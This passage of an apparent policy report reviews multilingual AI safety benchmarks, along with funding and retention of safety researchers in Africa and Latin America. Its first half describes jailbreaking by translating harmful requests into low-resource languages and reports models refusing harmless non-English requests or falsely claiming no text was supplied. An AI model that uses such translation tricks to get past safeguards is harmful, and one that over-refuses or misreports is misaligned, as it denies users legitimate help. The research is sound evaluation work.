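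Kenya could repeat the whole second test in Kiswahili without waiting for the network. The prompts are public on Moonshot, and anyone can download both models. The repeat would need about 1,400 replies, costing less than $50 at the API prices assumed earlier for the ten-language test, and about 47 hours of human checking. Kenya could reproduce the human verdicts exactly but not the automated scores, because Vij and colleagues don't name the model that scored the replies. The third test is harder to repeat because its report hides the names of all the models. With costs this low, staff time or an agreed division of work is more likely than a lack of money to explain Kenya's missing runs in the second test.

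## What regional languages and data add to safety research

Fluent speakers give a country bargaining power in a joint test only if the other participants need the speakers' knowledge and can't easily get it elsewhere. That knowledge may cover the language or local harms, such as how a scam works in Lagos or which groups Brazilians insult online. Recent tests suggest that local knowledge matters at least as much as language, and that outsiders can buy much of both.

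### Why refusals learned in English may not carry over

A model first learns language from a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. This training carries over to Hausa only if the model recognises a harmful request in Hausa as similar to the English ones.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises interpretability researchers' partial explanation of why models can fail to refuse harmful requests outside English. In 2024, researchers found that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, largely determines whether it refuses. A year later, Wang and colleagues reported from tests in 14 languages that this direction works across languages. The problem arises at an earlier step, where models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. A harmful request can therefore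 fail to trigger a working refusal mechanism.

A model may also fail to understand the request. This is a particular risk in Amharic because most tokenisers break its Ge'ez script into many small pieces.

The best-known figures on how language affects AI safeguards are old. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts how Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages (those with little digital text) in 2023. This raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to draw out harmful content as prompts in widely used ones.

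### What recent models do

Simply translating a harmful request into a low-resource language now gets a harmful reply much less often. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), a study from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). In 2023, GPT-3.5's rate in Kiswahili was 83% on prompts from the same collection. However, the 2026 study used only 47 of those prompts, and its models date from 2024 and 2025.

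*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of harmful requests in English and seven African languages. Replies were classed as harmful, refused or off-target. An off-target reply neither helps with the request nor clearly refuses it. The table gives percentages for English and the average for six of the African languages, excluding isiXhosa, for which some results were missing.

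| Model | Harmful (English → African languages) | Refused | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 3.4 → 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 → 18.5 | 83.0 → 61.1 | 5.6 → 20.4 |
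| *Average of all 16 models* | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

On average, refusals fell by about 15 percentage points, but harmful replies rose by less than two points. Most of the lost refusals became off-target replies. Akinode and colleagues attribute these mainly to poor comprehension, but Gemini also gave off-target replies to more than a fifth of the English requests, which it presumably understood, so some must be evasive. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse than Claude Opus 4.8, which matters where people choose a model by price.

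The figures for the African languages may be too low, because GPT-4.1 assigned the labels. Three native speakers per language checked 1,500 replies from five of the models and, by majority vote, judged 32.7% harmful. GPT-4.1's average for the same models and languages was about 18% over the full set of prompts. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25.7% and 9.3%. The 50 prompts in the human check may have been harder than average, but GPT-4.1 also matched the majority label only 65% of the time, ranging from 80% in Kiswahili to 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, matched it just under 70% of the time. The human check did not cover English, so the true gap between English and the African languages is still unknown.

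Other tests have found gaps of very different sizes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts but 35 (9.3%) to their 375 translations into five languages. *LSR* (2026) warns that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45–65% of harmful requests in West African languages. In South Asia, *IndicSafe* (2026) classed 18.7% of replies as unsafe across ten models and 12 languages, with GPT-4o at 20.7% and Qwen at 49.5%. Because results vary so much, a single figure for the "low-resource penalty" would mean little, and a government choosing a system needs results for that model in its own languages.

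People who make harmless requests can also get worse service. *IndicJR* (2026) found that models refused some harmless requests in South Asian languages, sometimes replying in English or falsely claiming that the user had supplied no text.

### Local harms, even in English

Akinode and colleagues' design lets readers separate the language of a request from its content. The first set of prompts is a translation of an American benchmark, JailbreakBench, that keeps its Western setting. For the second set, native speakers adapted the same requests to African places and institutions. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new prompts in English about harms such as election disinformation and scams run through religious channels, and native speakers then translated and localised the prompts.

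| Harmful replies | American prompts | Adapted to Africa | Written in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English | 1.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, seven African languages | 2.9% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, English | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, seven African languages | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.2% |

For both models, changing the content increased harmful replies more than changing the language did. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more harmful replies to the Nigerian prompts in English than in the African languages. Part of the increase comes from how the team filtered the third set, using GPT-5.2 to discard prompts that it easily refused. But they didn't filter the adapted set this way, and it also produced more harmful replies than the American prompts.

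This supports the claim that regions hold useful knowledge, but much of that knowledge doesn't depend on a regional language, since a Nigerian who writes only in English could have found many of these failures. The prompts also fit into JailbreakBench's ten existing categories of harm, so the writers contributed new cases but no new categories.

### Where Korean prompts drew less harm

A second language does not always weaken a model's safeguards. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaked security information. The American data company Scale AI built the benchmark with Korea's AI Safety Institute. For tasks that named particular places or agencies, the team prepared four versions, combining English or Korean text with an American or Korean setting.

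Across the 14 models tested, switching to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Some of the drop was excessive caution, because models also refused harmless Korean requests more often, in some cases about twice as often. But 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer.

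The prompts explain some of the result. Their writers had refined them in English against American models until they worked, and translation probably spoiled some of the tricks. When Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a plain request, the average difference between the languages shrank to about one point. The closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models from outside Korea complied more, by 6 points, as one would expect from the older studies.

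Korean has far more digital text than Yoruba or Amharic, so the result doesn't contradict TukaBench. But it shows that an evaluator who tests only translated attacks could mistake the attacks' failure for evidence that a model is safer in Korean.

### How a university in Goiás built MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes MiJaBench, a safety benchmark from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. Its 43,961 prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese, are each designed to make a model produce hateful text about one of 16 groups. Spanish appears to have no safety benchmark of this size.

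1. *Choosing the harm.* Most benchmarks put all attacks on minorities into one category, such as "identity hate". The Brazilian team wanted to know whether models protect some groups better than others, so they labelled every prompt by its target. The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine, including immigrants and the elderly, whom the English part leaves out.
2. *Finding source texts.* They drew about 2,000 hateful statements per group from an existing collection in each language. They didn't translate between the two, because an insult built on an American stereotype may mean nothing to a Brazilian.
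3. *Writing the items.* The open model Qwen 3 combined each statement with one of 8,400 short scenarios and one of four general methods of persuasion. Using the same methods for every group makes the groups comparable.
4. *Recruiting annotators.* Three bilingual specialists, two of them native speakers of Portuguese, checked 2,112 of the replies. They didn't rate how offensive a text was, since people from different places would disagree. They recorded whether the prompt was hostile, whether it named the right group, and whether the model had produced what it asked for.
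5. *Checking agreement.* Three language models voted on every reply, and the team compared their verdicts with the specialists'. They agreed on 91.3% of English replies and 89.6% of Portuguese ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 and 0.73.
6. *Scoring.* The score is the defence rate, the share of prompts to which a model gave a safe reply.

The team ran all the prompts on 14 models, which produced 615,454 replies. Within a single model, the defence rate varied by up to 42% depending only on the target group. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 resisted 31% of the English prompts against Black people but only 7% of those against people with mental disabilities. The smallest Qwen model resisted just 2% overall, so resistance improved with size much more for some groups than for others.

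The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, but the differences were smaller. Across the models, the defence rate for Black people was 12.3 points above the average in English and 4.9 points above it in Portuguese. For people with disabilities, it was 8.1 points below the average in English and 4.1 points below it in Portuguese. The English and Portuguese parts use different source texts, which may explain some of the difference between the languages.

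MiJaBench is good evidence that a Latin American university can find a weakness that larger laboratories' benchmarks had hidden. It is weaker evidence that the finding required Brazilian knowledge, because the weakness was more pronounced in English and both collections of hateful statements were largely machine-written. However, the team had created the Portuguese collection in earlier work, and a laboratory without Portuguese speakers could not have checked the Portuguese replies.

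All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the commercial ones were the small GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Repeating the test on current models would show whether developers have closed the gaps. Someone could also run it on LatamGPT, which appears to have no published safety results.

### When the translation fails instead of the model

The African benchmarks Uhura, IrokoBench and the 64-language AfroBench measure general ability rather than resistance to harmful requests. IrokoBench includes AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, the two tests on which small open models scored close to chance, as well as school mathematics problems. Uhura's questions cover science and common misconceptions. All three found that models do worse in African languages than in English. IrokoBench also found that some large models did better when software first translated the questions back into English, which suggests that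 their scores in the African languages understated their knowledge.

The benchmarks Uhura and IrokoBench use questions translated from English. If a translator has to invent a Yoruba word for a scientific term, the model may fail because no Yoruba speaker uses that word. A question about American law or customs still tests knowledge of the United States after it is translated. The score therefore partly measures the translation, and training the model on more Yoruba may improve it little.

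Poor translation, like a model's poor comprehension, usually makes the model look safer in a safety test. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate longer conversations into their four languages and found that the worse the translation, the less often models gave harmful replies. When native speakers corrected the first message and continued the conversation themselves, the rate of harmful conversations rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu.

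Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to better translation. But the English rate also rose, from 73% to 88%, and English needed no translation. Much of the rise may therefore have come from having a person who could adapt to each reply. Either way, the fully automatic test missed failures that a fluent speaker could find.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports the same problem. Software translated its prompts and labelled the replies, and its highest rate, 24% on one set of Yoruba prompts, is based on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

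Designers can address this in two ways, both of which need fluent speakers. They can test comprehension separately, as Akinode and colleagues did with 100 harmless requests. GPT-5.2 unexpectedly refused 72% of them in English. Designers can also have translators turn localised prompts back into English to confirm that the meaning has survived, as Lee and colleagues did with their Korean prompts.

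### Pay, ownership and licences

Hiring native speakers costs little compared with the rest of a research project. Akinode and colleagues hired them through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, in the countries where each language is mainly spoken. They paid $0.50 to correct and adapt a machine-translated prompt, $0.40 to correct one that mixed an African language with English, and $0.20 to judge a reply. At those rates, the work described in the paper would cost about $4,100 for all seven languages, excluding the Nigerian writers and the researchers' own time.

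The rates matched what the freelancers had asked for, but someone who spends three minutes on a prompt earns $10 an hour, while someone who needs ten minutes to repair a bad translation earns $3. Paying by the hour would remove the incentive to rush the worst translations, which need the most care.

The plan by Segun and colleagues calls for at least 25 languages. At TukaBench's rates, the freelance work for 25 would cost around $16,000, less than the cost of one fellow at the Cape Town programme. For the smaller languages, recruiting people would be harder than paying them. Akinode and colleagues left out languages for which they couldn't reliably find and check annotators, and models probably handle these languages worst.

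Most of the funding and authority for TukaBench came from outside Africa. The paper lists affiliations with Mila and McGill University in Montréal and with a Microsoft laboratory. Its funding came from Canada and an American philanthropic programme, and Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits. MiJaBench, by contrast, had Brazilian public funding and approval from its own university's ethics committee.

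Both teams publish their data for anyone to use, and TukaBench has an open licence. This lets a student in Kampala or Recife build on the work without asking permission. It also lets a developer train a model on the test prompts, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen them. Brito and colleagues forbid using MiJaBench to build malicious systems, but they can do little to enforce this once people have downloaded the files.

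A region could keep more control by publishing some of its test prompts and having a local university hold the rest, run them on each new model and release only the scores. Developers could not simply copy the unpublished prompts, though a company that received them through its API could still store them, and the university would need money for every round of tests. A licence could also let researchers and local firms use data for free while charging large companies. That would work best for data that companies need in large amounts, such as recorded speech, because a company can replace a few hundred test prompts cheaply.

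Annotators' rights need an agreement separate from consent to research use. TukaBench's freelancers consented to research use of their corrections, but that doesn't give them a share of later income or a say in who reuses the data. The contract has to settle both points before work starts, because nobody can withdraw a dataset once it has been openly released.

### Could developers do it themselves?

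Developers could hire the speakers. A large AI company can easily afford a bill of about $4,100, and ROK-FORTRESS shows that a commercial supplier, Scale AI, can organise skilled native speakers to write and localise difficult material. But Korean policy experts still decided how serious each kind of harm was, and five of the paper's 16 authors work for Korea's public institute. Scale AI also keeps the full instructions to its writers secret, so another country could not simply copy the process.

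Better models have also solved part of the problem. In TukaBench's African languages, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies 9.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for GPT-4o, and gave half as many off-target replies. But better comprehension can also lead to more harmful replies. On the Nigerian prompts in Amharic, Grok 4.3 gave fewer off-target replies than Grok 3 but more harmful ones (18.4% compared with 13.1%), apparently because it understood more of the requests and complied with some of them.

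The automated moderation tools PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard cover 17 and 119 languages respectively, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, but both learned largely from machine translations of English safety data. Independent tests still show weaknesses, such as low accuracy on hate speech in Tagalog. Testing a tool in each language is therefore a much better guide to how well it works than its list of supported languages.

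The objection holds if a region offers only its languages, but it is weaker when regional researchers choose what to look for. A developer has little commercial reason to search for its models' failures in Chichewa, and even less to publish them. A contractor tests for the harms the client lists, whereas the team in Goiás asked a question that the major benchmarks had left out.

There appears to be no public record of any of these regional benchmarks leading to a change in a commercial model or a formal standard. Harmful replies have fallen since 2023, which may be partly because researchers publicised the problem, but more capable models and broader training could equally explain it. The closest example of such influence comes from the joint tests, whose organisers changed some of their procedures because participating countries objected.

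Brito and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama to prefer safe replies over its own harmful ones, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%, so the training had taught it something more general than a list of protected groups. However, they didn't test the model on harmless requests, so it may simply have learned to refuse more often.

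## Whether trained people, programmes and funding stay in the region

A university that reruns a safety benchmark on every new model needs staff who stay from one model release to the next, and few groups in Latin America can promise that. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, had closed by June 2026, though the Buenos Aires hub BAISH was still growing.

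### Two closures and a survivor

Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together for a short residential course on AI and other catastrophic risks. After at least three camps in Brazil, its organisers held one in South Africa in November 2024, which 24 people attended. Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* gives the cost as about $61,000, or about $2,500 a person, although the items it lists add up to about $66,000.

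The organisers don't appear to have explained the closure publicly. An outright lack of money is not the obvious cause. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, records a grant of $652,465 in *Condor Camp* (2024), more than twice its grant of the year before. That money may have run out and not been replaced, or the people running the camp may have moved on. One organiser had already left during preparations for South Africa.

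The AI Futures Fellowship ran for eight weeks in January and February 2024 at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. According to *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, students and early-career researchers from anywhere in the world could apply. Each fellow worked on a project with a mentor, who received $1,000 and didn't have to come to Mexico. The organisers don't seem to have published how many fellows took part or why the programme closed. Because fellows could come from abroad and mentors could work remotely, probably few of the people involved were still in Mexico City that spring.

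BAISH works in one city year-round. Its monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers, and it supported some of a group of 16 Argentines who attended a conference in London in May 2026. But its finances are weak. In its appeal on Manifund, the hub says its existing grants cannot be used for salaries. The directors' own donations pay for a part-time operations lead and some community managers, and volunteers do the rest of the work.

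Some of Condor's work continued outside the camp. Two Brazilian participants wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV, a university in Rio de Janeiro. FGV also reports that two of its students returned to a later camp, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. In South Africa, participants founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

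It is unclear whether these efforts have outlasted the camp. Condor also helped students in Rio start impactRIO, a university club, in July 2023. A year later the club was still unofficial, and its organisers were unsure of its future.

### What programmes know about their graduates

No programme in the table appears to publish where its graduates live, so nobody can calculate what share of them leave.

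| Programme | Results the organisers report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BAISH | 5 people in full-time safety jobs; 20 in outside fellowships and courses | Own count |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | 4% in safety positions, 23% in safety research, 25% building safety communities | Surveys 6 or 12 months later; 70% replied |
| Condor Camp, South Africa | 8 of 24 applied for entry-level positions, of whom 2 reached the later stages | Organisers' final report |
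| AI Safety South Africa | At least 10 people made major career decisions in favour of safety | Own count |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 10 fellows took part; no job figures in the closing announcement | None |
| ILINA, Kenya | Individual successes, but apparently no overall rate | None |

Condor's follow-up in Brazil is the most systematic of these follow-ups, but its figures are hard to interpret. Condor gives no cohort sizes, and if its Brazilian camps were about as large as the South African one, 4% would be only one or two people. One of its two examples of a "position" is a part-time training place on SPAR. In the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to get as far without it, but people who have just enjoyed a free course may overrate its effect.

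The South African camp changed what participants saw as barriers to safety work. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to eight, and the number who named funding rose from five to ten. Condor had budgeted $8,000 for small project grants after the camp, but its final accounts don't list any.

The international fellowships that regional programmes feed into don't publish much more about where their alumni go. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine of them, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal. Most of the alumni working in safety were at non-profit organisations, and 11% of all alumni had gone on to another fellowship. The figures rest partly on AI tools and quick personal judgement, and they miss anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn. They also aren't broken down by nationality. ERA, another of the nine, has supported more than 200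 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* presents their experience through twelve testimonials.

Even an accurate count of the jobs trainees get would overstate what training achieves. Of the people who took one large international alignment course in 2022, 123 (37%) were later working on safety roughly full time. Eighteen of them had been doing so before the course, and the organisers estimated that only about 20 of the 123 would not have been doing this work without it. That share could be higher in a city with no other way into the field, but no regional programme has measured it.

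### Leaving, staying and working from home

Nobody appears to have counted the safety researchers who have left Africa or Latin America. General figures on the migration of AI workers would be a poor guide to such a small group, so the argument over losses depends on individual cases.

The employers that programmes name for their graduates give some support to the worry about losing trained people. BAISH names Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, none of them Argentine. Condor's other example of a position is a research assistant at GovAI, a British institute. On Manifund, AI Safety South Africa cites a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a British course provider, and a fellow at MATS, which is American. The programmes choose which successes to advertise, and they may prefer names that foreign donors recognise. Still, if many graduates had found safety jobs at local universities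 or ministries, some would probably appear on these lists.

Funders also pay people to leave much earlier, as undergraduates. Open Philanthropy (2022) set aside about $2.2 million for international students to study at universities in the United States and Britain. Not all of these students came from poorer countries, but the sum is larger than all the Latin American grants described below combined.

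An employer's address doesn't show where the employee lives, however. BAISH's five placements include some of its own directors, who still run the hub. Their donations pay its part-time staff, and their full-time jobs with foreign organisations presumably help fund those donations. In that case the region has kept the people and some of the money, but it loses much of their time, because someone with a full-time job elsewhere can work for the hub only on evenings and weekends.

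People with posts abroad also help others from their region enter the field. Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who is a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, co-founded and advised Condor Camp, which gave Brazilian students an introduction to the field that they could hardly have found elsewhere in Brazil at the time. The camp has since closed, which suggests that a well-connected founder cannot replace full-time local staff.

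The evidence that emigrants come back for good is much weaker. None of the programmes appears to report a graduate who took a safety job abroad and later returned to a permanent one at home. The two mentors who returned to Condor Camp were former participants, but nothing indicates that they had emigrated. This doesn't show that nobody returns, because most of these programmes are only a few years old and a researcher who left in 2024 may not have finished a doctorate yet.

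Visa rules could help or hurt a region's efforts to keep safety researchers. A researcher who can't get into Britain or the United States may build something at home, and Cape Town's organisers hope to attract such people from other countries too. Others may give up on safety work if the training they need is only available abroad. Visas also affect people who don't want to emigrate, such as the Indian researcher who missed the Geneva dialogue. These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have measured how visa refusals have changed the careers of safety researchers from these regions.

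### Too few jobs to stay for

Trained people who want to stay in the region need somewhere to work. As of June 2026, Latin America appeared to have no university laboratory devoted to technical AI safety that had permanent academic posts, its own computing power and a multi-year research programme. The region's universities have strong groups in machine learning and language technology, and the team in Goiás showed with MiJaBench that such a group can do safety research. But a student in the region who wanted a career in interpretability would have no obvious department to join.

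Buenos Aires comes closest to having a laboratory. BAISH lists Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR) as a sister project and describes it as an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires working on alignment, governance and evaluations. If FAIR has salaried researchers and its own budget, the region already has the beginnings of a laboratory. But FAIR may be mainly a name under which academics and students collaborate, in which case it lacks paid researchers and dedicated funding, like other groups in the region.

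Without such laboratories, people do safety research for short periods. In 2026 Apart Research organised a weekend hackathon for the Global South with local partners. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, by AI Safety México, describes simultaneous events in Mérida and Guadalajara, with others joining remotely. Students on Carreras con Impacto's mentoring scheme for Latin Americans work at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks, or at least 140 hours in total. An AISAR scholar gets about 520 hours, which is enough to replicate a published result or write a first paper, but probably not to follow a surprising result through several rounds of experiments. The next group often starts on a new question.

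The scholar also needs money to live on. In Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, a researcher in Buenos Aires put living costs at $1,500 a month, including $500 for rent. AISAR's stipend of $600 for a half-time place would cover 40% of that. The researcher wanted $4,000 to get through two months of job interviews and work on a grant proposal. AISAR's Iván Arcuschin had already agreed to mentor them if the grant came through.

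Permanent posts would not be especially expensive. At the $3,000 a month that BAISH wants for senior staff, five researchers would cost $180,000 a year before computing and overheads, and Condor Camp's 2024 grant could have paid them for about three and a half years. Researchers able to lead a laboratory might ask for more, since foreign employers can outbid local ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that Latin America lacked laboratories partly because funders chose to pay for introductory programmes instead.

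*Running the Bogotá Hub*, an organiser's account of the city's part in the hackathon, identifies a different bottleneck. It reports 179 applicants and a cost of $104 per participant, and concludes that neither talent nor money was the main limit: "What limited everything was organizer time." That is convincing for a weekend event. But organisers are short of time largely because nobody pays them, so over a year the lack of money for salaries is also a limit.

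The University of Cape Town has gone further by advertising doctoral and research assistant positions in AI safety at its African hub, alongside the planned honours courses. Doctoral students stay for several years and can help supervise newcomers, which three-month fellows can't do. The hub's outcomes page mentions training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and six or more publications, but the wording is so general that these could be targets or results.

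### Where the money comes from

One estimate from 2026 says Coefficient Giving has spent roughly $800,000 on building up AI safety in Latin America, but its grants database, which still uses the name Open Philanthropy, shows about twice that. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records the camp's first grant. Its *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses* and *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* record two more. Open Philanthropy also supported a programme at ITAM on catastrophic risks from AI, apparently the AI Futures Fellowship, and recommended a grant for AISAR that Good Ventures lists.

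| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2024 | Residential programme for Brazilian students | $652,465 |
| ITAM programme | Research on catastrophic risks from AI | $390,155 |
| Condor Camp, 2023 | Residential programme for Brazilian students | $301,197 |
| Carreras con Impacto | Mentoring and online courses in Spanish | $189,000 |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | AI policy work in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 |
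| AISAR, 2025 | Research scholarships in Buenos Aires | $77,000 |
| *Total* | | *$1,719,817* |

Some of this money went to other regions or other risks. The ITAM programme took people from all over the world, and the Observatorio also works in Europe. Without those two grants, the total is still about $1.2 million.

About 78% of the money in the table went to the two programmes that have closed. Those grants did not necessarily fail, because a camp can change people's careers before it closes, and the funder could not have known in 2023 which programme would last. But AISAR, the Buenos Aires scholarship that pays local students to do research under local academics, received the smallest of the six grants, less than 5% of the money.

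Grants from different organisations may depend on the same donor. BAISH lists four grants totalling $60,500, including $12,500 directly from Coefficient Giving and $15,000 from BlueDot Impact. But BlueDot has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so BAISH could lose both sources if Coefficient Giving stopped funding this kind of work.

South African groups have a wider mix of funders. AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and won $134,000 from the British government's AI Security Institute for research on evaluations. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it funded the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship alongside the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the three is South African. When applications opened, the fellowship had money for six fellows and room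 for 15, and it eventually took ten.

### When one funder stops

When a region relies on one or two donors, losing one can stop nearly all its work at once, whereas a field with more varied funding would lose only some projects. Organisers saw this risk when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had given heavily to work on catastrophic risks through the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The promised money disappeared, and groups in Latin America cancelled outreach they had planned.

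Groups outside the Global South can be this exposed too. Arkose, which advised professionals on moving into AI safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. It then closed for lack of funding, after applying to every major funder of such work and several minor ones. Its staff said they had received little to no feedback. A regional group can therefore do well by its own measures and still close, and its staff will have fewer other safety jobs nearby than staff in London or San Francisco.

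New money is available this autumn, but mainly for other countries. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures offer about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make advanced AI safer. That is nearly six times the total in the table above. Applications close on 23 October 2026.

Its examples of relevant middle powers are Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with the EU. The list is not fixed, so a Brazilian or Kenyan team can apply, but it would first have to show that its country qualifies. A Brazilian team could cite the country's market and diplomats. A team in a smaller economy would have a harder time, since the call emphasises chip supply chains, capital and state capacity. Most grants will be between $100,000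 and $2 million, so even one at the low end would exceed AISAR's entire grant. A group that meets the conditions could fund several permanent posts, but it would still be relying on a single grant from another foreign philanthropic funder.

### Whose agenda the money serves

Foreign money also raises doubts about whose interests a programme serves. When American philanthropists pay for nearly all of a region's safety programmes, a local university or ministry may see the programmes as part of a foreign campaign and decline to work with them. That makes the field more dependent on the same donors, because local institutions are the ones that could replace them. The problem would be worst for BAISH's planned policy group, which is meant to advise Argentine politicians, because opponents could dismiss its advice as foreign lobbying.

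There appears to be no survey of how officials or universities view these programmes, so the size of the problem is unknown, though the University of Buenos Aires was willing to host AISAR. Other parts of AI also commonly receive foreign money, such as the British and Canadian grant for the Cape Town cluster and support from Amazon's cloud company for LatamGPT. Safety programmes attract more suspicion partly because their donors have a particular view of which risks matter most. Open Philanthropy files most of the Latin American grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which does not describe what a ministry worried about unfair loan decisions wants.

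Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly, but its stated purposes suggest it could reply, as BAISH does, that work on global dangers matters wherever people do it. It could add that the AISAR grant supports research in Buenos Aires. Astralis makes a more political case, that AI will probably be safer if more democratic countries help to shape it. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses the region's lack of say in what to fund. A donor could give the region some say by letting a panel from there choose among the applicants, or by giving a university several years of unrestricted money for posts.

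Domestic public money would be the more lasting remedy. Research councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI in general, but none appears to have a programme for safety. Public money still reaches the field indirectly. It helped pay for MiJaBench, and AISAR's mentors work at a public university. India has a small budget for safe and trusted AI within its national mission. In Africa, the clearest case of a government paying for technical safety research is the British government's grant to AI Safety South Africa.

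A research council could start by naming evaluation and interpretability as eligible subjects in its ordinary AI funding calls, which would not require a new programme. Safety researchers would then compete with people working on crops or medical scans, and at first they might often lose. Those who won would have a local reviewer's approval and, in many systems, several years of funding.
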